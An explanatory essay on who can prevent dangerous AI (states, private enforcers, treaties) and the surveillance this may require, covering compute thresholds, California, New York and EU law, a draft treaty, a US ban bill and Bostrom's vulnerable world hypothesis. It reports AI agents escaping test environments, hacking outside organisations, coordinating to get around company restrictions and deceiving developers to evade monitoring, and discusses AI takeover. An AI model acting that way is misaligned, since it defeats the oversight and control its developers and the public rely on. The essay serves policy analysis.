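# Distributed and state-led prevention of dangerous AI, and the risk of surveillance

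## What it takes to prevent dangerous AI, and who can do it

Preventing dangerous AI means stopping people from building, releasing or using AI systems that could cause harm on a very large scale. Proposals differ mainly in who stops them. In state-led prevention, governments make the rules, look for violations and punish them, alone or by treaty. In distributed enforcement, many private parties detect or pursue violations, usually for a reward or damages. Distributed defence instead makes society harder to harm, for example through better-patched software or faster vaccine production, so governments need to prohibit fewer systems.

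A state determined to find every dangerous AI project may end up watching a great many people, while private parties may miss the one project that mattered. How much weight each concern deserves depends a good deal on how people make and run AI models.

### Training, running and copying a model

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question.

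Both take compute, the processing work that chips do. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A law can set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. California and New York have set theirs at 10^26 operations.

That number is easier to grasp in chips. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, does roughly 10^15 operations a second at best. One H100 would need 10^11 seconds to reach the threshold, or more than 3,000 years. Ten thousand of them would need just under four months, and longer in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. (Since chips vary, analysts often give the size of a cluster in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing capacity.)

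Running a trained model, called inference, takes far less computation than training it. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), and inference takes about two. A model with a trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 10^26 operations to train, and about 2 × 10^12 to process each token afterwards. An H100 could do the arithmetic for one token in two thousandths of a second, but memory is a tighter limit. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so it takes thirteen H100s to hold one copy.

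Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running one takes "only a few", according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. A company serving millions of customers still needs large data centres for inference, but a group that wants one working copy does not.

This makes the weights the main thing to guard. Anyone with a copy can skip the expensive training, and a terabyte of weights fits on a portable drive. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these open-weight models can't be recalled. Barnett argues that even an unreleased model poses a problem, because a government that deleted it would struggle to prove to its rivals that no copy survived. Barnett concludes that governments should stop dangerous models before training, when making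 one still requires a building full of chips. This argument depends on present technology. Barnett concedes that the line between training and inference may blur, and the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling.

### What counts as dangerous

People in this debate call a system dangerous if it might help someone commit mass harm, for instance by showing them how to make a biological weapon, or if it might escape the control of the people who built or use it. They also call a system dangerous if it does neither itself but might be good enough at AI research to produce a successor that does. Loss of control has already been reported. In 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, left test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked outside organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc,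 2026).

California's legislature has written the first two reasons into law. The text of its act SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have played one of three parts in it:

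- It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evaded the control of its developer or user.

Barnett defines dangerous AI more broadly, to include any system that can cause catastrophic harm directly or substantially help develop one that can, and any system that somebody could modify to do either. The argument for this breadth is that once a model can do AI research by itself, its owner could make rapid progress just by running it, without a giant training run that an inspector could notice.

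The wide definition also covers useful models. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers, point out that a model able to discuss virology in detail might speed up work on a weapon or a vaccine, depending on who is asking. Skill at programming and research is at least as open to both helpful and harmful use. A ban on every model that could help build a dangerous one would probably cover models that most buyers want for ordinary work. A rule about harmful uses would spare those buyers, but someone would have to find out what people are using their models for.

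### Making the rule, detecting violations, imposing the sanction

Prevention by rule involves three tasks, and neither states nor private parties have a monopoly on any of them.

| Task | How a state does it | How private parties do it |
|---|---|---|
| Making the rule | A legislature sets a compute threshold or requires a licence | Developers write safety policies; insurers set conditions for cover |
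| Detecting violations | Inspectors visit sites; an agency demands documents | Employees inform; auditors test; business customers complain |
| Imposing the sanction | A public authority fines the firm or withdraws the model | Injured people sue for damages; insurers cancel cover |

Most real proposals combine state and market measures. A parliament might pass a ban and pay informers to find the people breaking it, or require firms to hire private auditors and leave the fines to a regulator. It is therefore usually more useful to ask whether each task falls to the state or the market than to ask this of a whole scheme.

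Detecting violations is often the hard part. Curl and Rozenshtein note that an official can check fairly easily whether a chip shipment crossed a border, but much less easily whether a company's internal practice matches its public promises. Enforcing those promises depends on whistleblowers, audits and investigations, which cost more and find less. They also cite research showing that the certainty of punishment deters crime far more than its severity, and infer that money spent on monitoring may do more good than higher fines. That seems right for most corporate misconduct, but it is less reassuring when each missed project could kill millions. Catching nine offenders in ten would be very good policing for burglary but a failure for projects that dangerous.

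A court can sanction only a defendant it can identify and reach, which Curl and Rozenshtein say often rules out foreign adversaries, anonymous offenders and autonomous AI systems. For these cases they see more promise in a chokepoint, a scarce input such as advanced chips, through which a government can control people it could never sue. Lawsuits also come after the harm, although the prospect of one may make a firm careful beforehand. Curl and Rozenshtein think preventive rules are most valuable when the damage is irreversible. However, such rules require lawmakers to predict the harm and may forbid too much.

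### Whom the enforcer watches

Finding violations requires observing someone, and who is observed matters a great deal. The options fall into four levels, from least to most intrusive.

1. Facilities. Inspectors or devices watch data centres and chip factories. In the regime that Barnett describes, governments gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and check that nobody uses them for prohibited training.
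2. Firms. Officials examine a developer's documents, test results and internal conduct, and sometimes the model itself.
3. Named specialists. An authority keeps track of particular people. Barnett suggests tracking AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, and notes that fairly few people can advance the frontier.
4. The whole population. An authority collects information about everyone, including people it has no reason to suspect, in order to find the few who matter.

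The scale ranks schemes by who is observed, but it indicates little about how closely. Monitoring a rented data centre can be quite invasive if the monitors see every job on the chips, because those jobs belong to the customers. Some measures also fall between the steps. For example, Barnett considers asking internet providers to look for data transfers typical of distributed training, in which many small clusters train one model together. To find a handful of hidden projects, the providers would have to examine the traffic of ordinary subscribers.

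An enforcer's place on the scale can also change without anyone deciding to change it. If developers learn to make dangerous models with less compute, monitoring only the largest data centres will no longer be enough. Governments would have to monitor smaller clusters too, which Barnett expects to be harder and more intrusive. If a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough, Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible. Whether a government would then give up on prevention or move to the fourth step is one of the most disputed questions in this debate.

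### The law in December 2026

So far, governments' main laws on frontier models go no further than the second step. California was the first US state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The heaviest duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

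Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher.

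SB 53 combines distributed and state-led prevention. Each firm writes much of the rule itself, in its own framework, and the state penalises it for breaking that framework. Detection relies on reports from the firm, the public and employees. Staff who work on the risk of critical incidents may take concerns to the authorities, and can sue an employer that retaliates. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest firm subject to the law's full duties, so a determined company could choose to break its framework and pay the penalty.

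New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, including its definition of catastrophic risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the office, name its main owners and contacts, and pay a share of the office's costs. This resembles registration more than licensing, because the developer does not need approval for its model. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for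 later ones. Private parties cannot sue under the act, but they keep their remedies under other laws.

The European Union has stronger tools. According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its training took at least 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American one. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for such models since August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing force: the office can demand documents; evaluate a model, with outside experts and access to the source code if necessary; and require changes, up to restricting a model's sale or recalling it. Fines run to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at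 more than €9 billion.

Private parties also contribute by providing information. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers, and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model.

The AI Office needs staff to use its powers, and Christoph judges it badly short of them. A recall can stop a provider from offering an open-weight model, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. The Act also exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers what happens during a company's tests. Stanciuc reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the escaped agents in October and was still assessing their replies in early December.

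None of these laws caps the size of a training run, and none sends inspectors into data centres as a matter of routine.

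## The case for state prevention while AI needs large data centres

Advocates of a ban, or of a cap on training, think such laws do not address the main danger. Ordinary regulation depends on people surviving their mistakes. When a chemical plant leaks, for example, a regulator fines the owner and other owners improve their valves. This approach may not work for superintelligence, AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could probably survive AI-assisted wars, bioweapons or police states, but that AI systems that took power from humans would keep it and might well kill everyone.

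The argument does not require anyone to be sure of this. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop, and say many experts put the chance at about that. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. These are opinions, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, but even someone who thinks the chance is 1% could support a ban. Someone who thinks it is one in a million probably couldn't, because the downsides of a ban would then look much larger than the risk.

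A ban would also have to hold everywhere, since a superintelligence built in one country would threaten all the others. In 2025, Scher and colleagues roughly estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both paused but other countries did not, they estimated that the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. This is why supporters turn to states, since insurers and courts have little power over a lab that a foreign government wants to protect.

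A worldwide ban looks feasible because the chips for frontier training are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain, so enforcers have a limited number of places to look. Supporters want to act while that is still true.

### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has warned about superintelligence for many years. They have drafted a full treaty, which makes their proposal unusually easy to examine.

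The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its Executive Council, which could later admit other powers. A small council could change the rules quickly as the technology changed. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks, but each country would also gather its own evidence about the other, because neither would rely on international inspectors alone. Other governments could gain security and access to AI infrastructure by joining the coalition, and might face sanctions if they refused.

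The core of the agreement is a limit on the size of new training runs, with two thresholds:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule for new training | A past model of that size |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring | GPT-2 (2019), roughly 10^21 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | GPT-3 (2020), about 3 × 10^23 |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited | DeepSeek-R1, about 4 × 10^24; gpt-oss-120B, about 5 × 10^24 |

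DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese lab, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B were both near the frontier in 2025, and each took four or five times as much computing to train as the upper threshold allows. That threshold is a tenth of the level at which the EU starts to count a model as a systemic risk, and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another one on that scale.

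Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous system, and they think setting it too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low. The same amount of compute also produces a more capable model each year, so a model trained just under the limit after the treaty took effect could be considerably better than a 2025 model of the same size.

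To enforce the limit, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as they left the factory and check how they were used. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They can hold one copy of the largest open-weight models, so a small firm could still run one on its own premises without inspection.

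This rule supports the higher threshold better than the lower one. Sixteen H100s, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, and longer in practice. An unmonitored cluster is therefore a poor way to break the prohibition, unless its owner can link it to many others. But the same chips would pass 10^22 in about a week. Anyone with half a million dollars could skip the approval process for smaller runs, and the coalition would need some other way to detect these runs.

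Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which still need development, could later take over some of the inspectors' work. Police and intelligence agencies would help find the chips in the first place by combining sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers.

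The treaty would also restrict research, a step its drafters call "controversial and normally a bad idea". They propose it because better algorithms would otherwise let ever smaller clusters do what the treaty was meant to prevent. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. The restrictions would cover work towards more capable general AI and work that could defeat the inspections, with exemptions for specialised applications such as self-driving cars.

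Enforcement would extend beyond facilities and firms to named specialists. As in Barnett's proposal, governments would interview people with the skills to do the forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would supply further evidence. Inspectors of permitted training runs would also check that developers used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

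The coalition would first use export controls on chips and chipmaking machines against open violators and countries that never joined. It could then apply diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and if those failed, countries could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the AI project. The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues would lift it only under conditions such as a several-year record of researchers solving alignment problems, which are problems in getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

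### Force, and who would defect

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the same institute, say more bluntly that those other means could include military force. In their 2025 book, they argue that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, they accept that signatories might have to use force against a country determined to press ahead, even at the risk of war. They want the signatories to announce this clearly in advance so that nobody miscalculates. They cite the limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

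They expect such cases to be rare, because a government that understood the danger would have no reason to cheat. But they concede that a leader who saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of extinction might take the gamble. The risk of cheating therefore depends largely on what leaders believe. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump told the UN in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A president who holds that view sees superintelligence as worth pursuing, while Yudkowsky and Soares consider pursuing it suicidal. Scher and colleagues admit that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

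The nuclear comparison also supports their case less than they suggest. North Korea has never used its bombs against its enemies, as they note, but it did build them in defiance of international law. Other countries could tolerate this because a stored bomb kills nobody. By their own account, a finished superintelligence would be fatal whatever its owner intended, so a ban would also have to prevent anyone from building one.

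### What the ban would mean for ordinary people

Yudkowsky and Soares think a worldwide ban on superintelligence would add little to state power, even if it were enforced by inspectors, intelligence agencies and possibly air strikes. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, they argue that governments have long banned dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. They add that their treaty would also forbid governments to build superintelligence, so it would not move a powerful technology from companies to the state.

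The argument that state prevention can preserve liberty depends mainly on timing. While frontier training still needs large data centres, enforcers can leave almost everyone alone. If chips and algorithms keep improving, someone might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop in ten years. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop those improvements before that happens. They say that, with that done, controls could be no more intrusive for the average person than those on nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to do so.

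This answer works well for the average person, but less well for an AI researcher who has to attend interviews about their work, or for a university that owns seventeen H100 chips. It also holds only for a limited time. Scher and colleagues write that once someone has trained a system that could cause catastrophe merely by running, or substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control inference as well, through "more invasive measures".

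That point may be close. In November 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, though this use falls short of automating research. The finding makes it doubtful that a ban adopted in 2027 or 2028 could be as unintrusive as the one its supporters describe, although they can reasonably say that it also makes their case more urgent.

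Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty "could be misused for authoritarian abuse". They identify centralised AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers as the elements open to such abuse. They suggest limiting the risk through shared international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency.

They also argue that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. Anyone worried about the power of inspectors should weigh this concentration of power too. However, the comparison favours the treaty only if someone is likely to build superintelligence fairly soon. If the technology turned out to be much further off than they think, the world would have accepted the new powers for very little benefit.

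Their appeal to precedent is weaker. They note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own residents, and restricts nuclear research. This shows that the treaty would be less novel than it sounds, but not whether governments have used those powers well.

### The bills of 2026

Until 2026, proposals of this kind came mostly from researchers and campaigners. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). On September 23, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and place a temporary pause on less powerful systems.

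According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as any system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

An earlier version was broader. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released on September 3, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. On the same day, OpenAI released a model called Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI about as capable as a human at nearly everything, so "match"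 might have covered a product that was already public.

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, ten times the limit in the draft treaty, so it would not cover DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its full staff and had issued clear rules. The department would then run a full licensing system, unlike New York's registration scheme. Companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before developing a system and obtain approval before releasing it.

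The department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their existence and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that normally means forced dissolution. Companies could treat California's capped fines as a business expense, but not this penalty.

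The sponsors base their case for it partly on the record of voluntary promises. Their announcement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or delay development if their models became too capable for their safeguards. It also describes an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. By this account, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors have an interest in making the incident sound alarming, but a delay that long is a reason not to leave detection to the developer.

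The argument that one defector is enough weakens the case for a unilateral pause. If Scher and colleagues are right about the six months, an American pause would achieve little unless other countries followed. The bill would require the new department to seek agreements with them, but the pause would take effect without those agreements, and Casar acknowledges that some people in the technology industry object to this. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

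*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Britain has a bill with the same aim. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a lawmaker who defended a ban on grounds of national sovereignty, saying that a superintelligence developed in the country would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans. Britain would need them, because a domestic ban would not protect it from a system built abroad.

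### Would the American bill ban today's AI?

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, argues that it would. Schlangen objects to a separate clause on "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which the bill defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. According to Roll Call, others are the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

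Schlangen then cites the sponsors' own September press release, in which they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, another listed trait. If that is true, leading companies already possess forbidden systems. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so a company could not escape them just by showing that it did not intend to break the law.

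The objection seems right about the wording of this clause. How much acceleration counts as "great" is debatable, but the sponsors themselves said "automate". The objection does not apply to the definition of superintelligence, which is much harder to meet. Covering existing models is not obviously a mistake either, since the sponsors think these models are already out of control. The department must supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company might be able to alter a model instead of destroying it. But it would be hard to remove a model's skill at AI research without also damaging its skill at ordinary programming.

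The word "possess" could also make a law aimed at a handful of companies apply to a great many private computers, which Yudkowsky and Soares say an early ban would avoid. Schlangen mentions no compute threshold in this clause. If there is none, and an open-weight model has one of the six traits, everyone who has downloaded it holds an illegal system. One of those traits, deceiving humans, may not require a very large model. A minimum size, or an exemption for copies already in circulation, would largely remove the problem.

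Schlangen's complaint that the bill punishes systems for what they could do, rather than for harm they have done, is less persuasive, because anyone who thinks the harm would be irreversible has to act before it happens. Casar has proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and thinks it might win some Republican votes. The skinny bill would still need to define the term, which the September bill mentions once without defining it.

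### Milder plans

All these bans would give up benefits of AI to reduce its risks. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, called the American bill "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would sacrifice useful capabilities. Casar replies, correctly, that the bill leaves many AI systems alone, but the most capable future systems might also be the most useful in medicine. Several other state-led plans try to keep more of these benefits.

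Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, set out one of them in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He proposes capping training at 10^27 operations, a thousand times the draft treaty's limit. A second cap would limit the speed at which anyone could run a system to 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s working at full capacity. Below the caps, developers would need licences, with stricter conditions for systems that combined more autonomy, generality and intelligence. The aim is to keep powerful tools while preventing systems that could replace people altogether.

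Governments would enforce the caps partly through the hardware. For instance, a chip could confirm its own location and stop working without a valid digital licence. This might require fewer inspectors than the draft treaty would, and less knowledge of what individual researchers were doing. But whoever issued the licences could switch off other people's data centres, so that power would need careful limits.

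Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would slow AI development instead of banning superintelligence. In February 2026 he said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to do this if other countries slowed down too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said something similar in January, but added the condition that other companies also pause. Slowing down would give safety research time to catch up while useful products continued to appear, and it would not require a legal definition of superintelligence.

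But a company or government gives up little by making such an offer while nobody else accepts it. Each company can sincerely wait for the others, and each government for its rivals, while development continues at full speed. Someone has to arrange for them all to slow down together and then check that they have. Representative Ro Khanna has called for a US–China agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Scher and colleagues want much more, but they would accept something similar as a start. Their plan for introducing the treaty begins with transparency and confidence-building, and leaves the prohibitions until governments are willing to adopt them.

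## The argument that some technologies require mass surveillance

If dangerous AI projects became small enough to run at home, a government might have to watch everyone to prevent disaster. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, is the best-known argument that some technology could make such surveillance necessary. The paper is about technology in general, and AI is only a minor example.

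### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot un-invent a technology, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

Nuclear weapons might have required mass surveillance if they had been easy to make. Building a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose physicists in the 1930s had found instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would have failed sooner or later, because scientists elsewhere would have made the same discovery. Governments could hardly have confiscated all the metal and glass.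 Among the millions of people able to destroy a city, some would have done it out of hatred, for extortion, or just to see what happened.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this story. It holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for a world order like today's, which has three features:

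- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

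Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (more than a billion people), or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

| Type | Example | Source of the danger | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | Many people can cause mass destruction, and a few want to | Preventive policing |
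| 2a | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to cause destruction | Global governance |
| 2b | Much worse global warming | A great many people each gain by doing a little harm | Global governance, sometimes with policing |
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Nobody foresees the danger | No reliable one; caution might help |

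Preventive policing means watching people closely enough to intercept them before they act. Bostrom thinks type 1 requires it because punishment cannot deter someone who is willing to die, and because society cannot tolerate even a few successful attacks. A weapon can qualify without being very easy to make if it is destructive enough. Most cities would probably survive if a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but civilisation probably would not survive if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions.

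Policing citizens does little to prevent type 2a disasters, where the dangerous actor is usually a state. It might even make them worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people. In type 2b, a government can usually fine polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter much if a few escape, so the hard part is getting every government to set a rule against polluting.

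Bostrom classifies a race to build superintelligence as type 2a, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to someone more reckless. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues is an agreement between states, which suits this type of problem. AI would become a type 1 problem only if very many people could build or run a catastrophic system, which depends largely on how much compute that takes.

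### The freedom tag

To show what very intensive policing might look like, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until investigators need them. Encryption would not hide a plotter's messages, because the cameras could see the screen.

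Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. With the 2019 population, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumed future price, not an estimate of the system's cost in 2019.

Bostrom adds that the system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, which supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. A government that counted on those savings would be planning from the start for function creep, the use of a surveillance power for purposes other than the one that justified it.

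### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom gave the freedom tag its Orwellian name on purpose, as a reminder of how people could misuse such a system. He does not propose the tag, and endorses something more limited. His main claim is that civilisation would need real-time surveillance of the whole world if it were to have a general ability to cope with type 1 inventions. Whether any such invention is possible is an "open question", though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none is.

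Together these claims give a pro tanto reason for more surveillance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. Bostrom says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He offers "no judgment" on whether it is strong enough, and says almost nothing about the drawbacks, on the ground that people already know them. His practical suggestions are much milder, and include background checks in some laboratories, better tracking of key materials, and having a few closely monitored firms synthesise DNA instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

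Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, interprets the surveillance system as an extreme measure, best considered when the hypothesis is very likely true and a catastrophic technology is imminent. This reading fits the cautious tone of Bostrom's paper but not its argument about timing. Bostrom points out that a reliable system would take many years to build, while a blogger might explain how to misuse a laboratory's result within a week of its publication. If so, a government that waited until the danger was imminent would act too late. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to start building the system before knowing whether it will ever be necessary. This is probably the most contentious part of Bostrom's paper.

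### A million actors, or twenty

The chance of a catastrophe rises with the number of actors able to cause one. Suppose each of N actors has a probability q of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If they decide independently, all of them refrain with probability (1 − q)^N, so the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − q)^N. The table takes q to be one in a million.

| Capable actors | Attempts that policing stops | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
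|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | 0.002% |
| 1,000,000 | None | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 1% |

Surveillance has almost nothing to prevent when there are only twenty actors, but with a million, policing that stops 90% of attempts still leaves a nearly 10% chance each year that one succeeds. Even a 1% annual risk adds up to about 40% over fifty years, and keeping the risk to 1% over a century would mean stopping 99.99% of attempts.

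*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses the same formula over longer periods. To estimate roughly how many people might one day be able to misuse a genetic technique, Sotos, a physician, counted the people named on scientific articles about such techniques. Almost 180,000 names appeared on five or more articles in eight years. In a later essay, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), Sotos calculates that if 3,000 biologists were able to end civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so every year, civilisation would have an even chance of lasting 231 years. With 30,000 biologists, that falls to 23 years. The probabilities are assumptions, because nobody has measured how likely a biologist is to end civilisation.

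The formula also assumes that one person's decision does not affect another's, which is unlikely. If attackers copied or joined one another while q stayed the same, there would be fewer years with an attack but more attacks in each of those years. The first attack might also raise q by giving other people the idea.

q also varies from person to person. It is practically zero for most people and may be close to one for a few. Sotos notes that a single capable actor who is certain to attack makes disaster certain, and Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred. The example also leaves out defences, failed attempts and growth in the number of capable people.

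The figure for twenty actors understates the risk if they are governments or companies in a race, because their decisions depend more on incentives than on rare madness. If each of twenty AI developers independently had a 1% chance of launching a catastrophic system in a given year, there would be an 18% chance that at least one would do so, and watching the general public would not reduce it.

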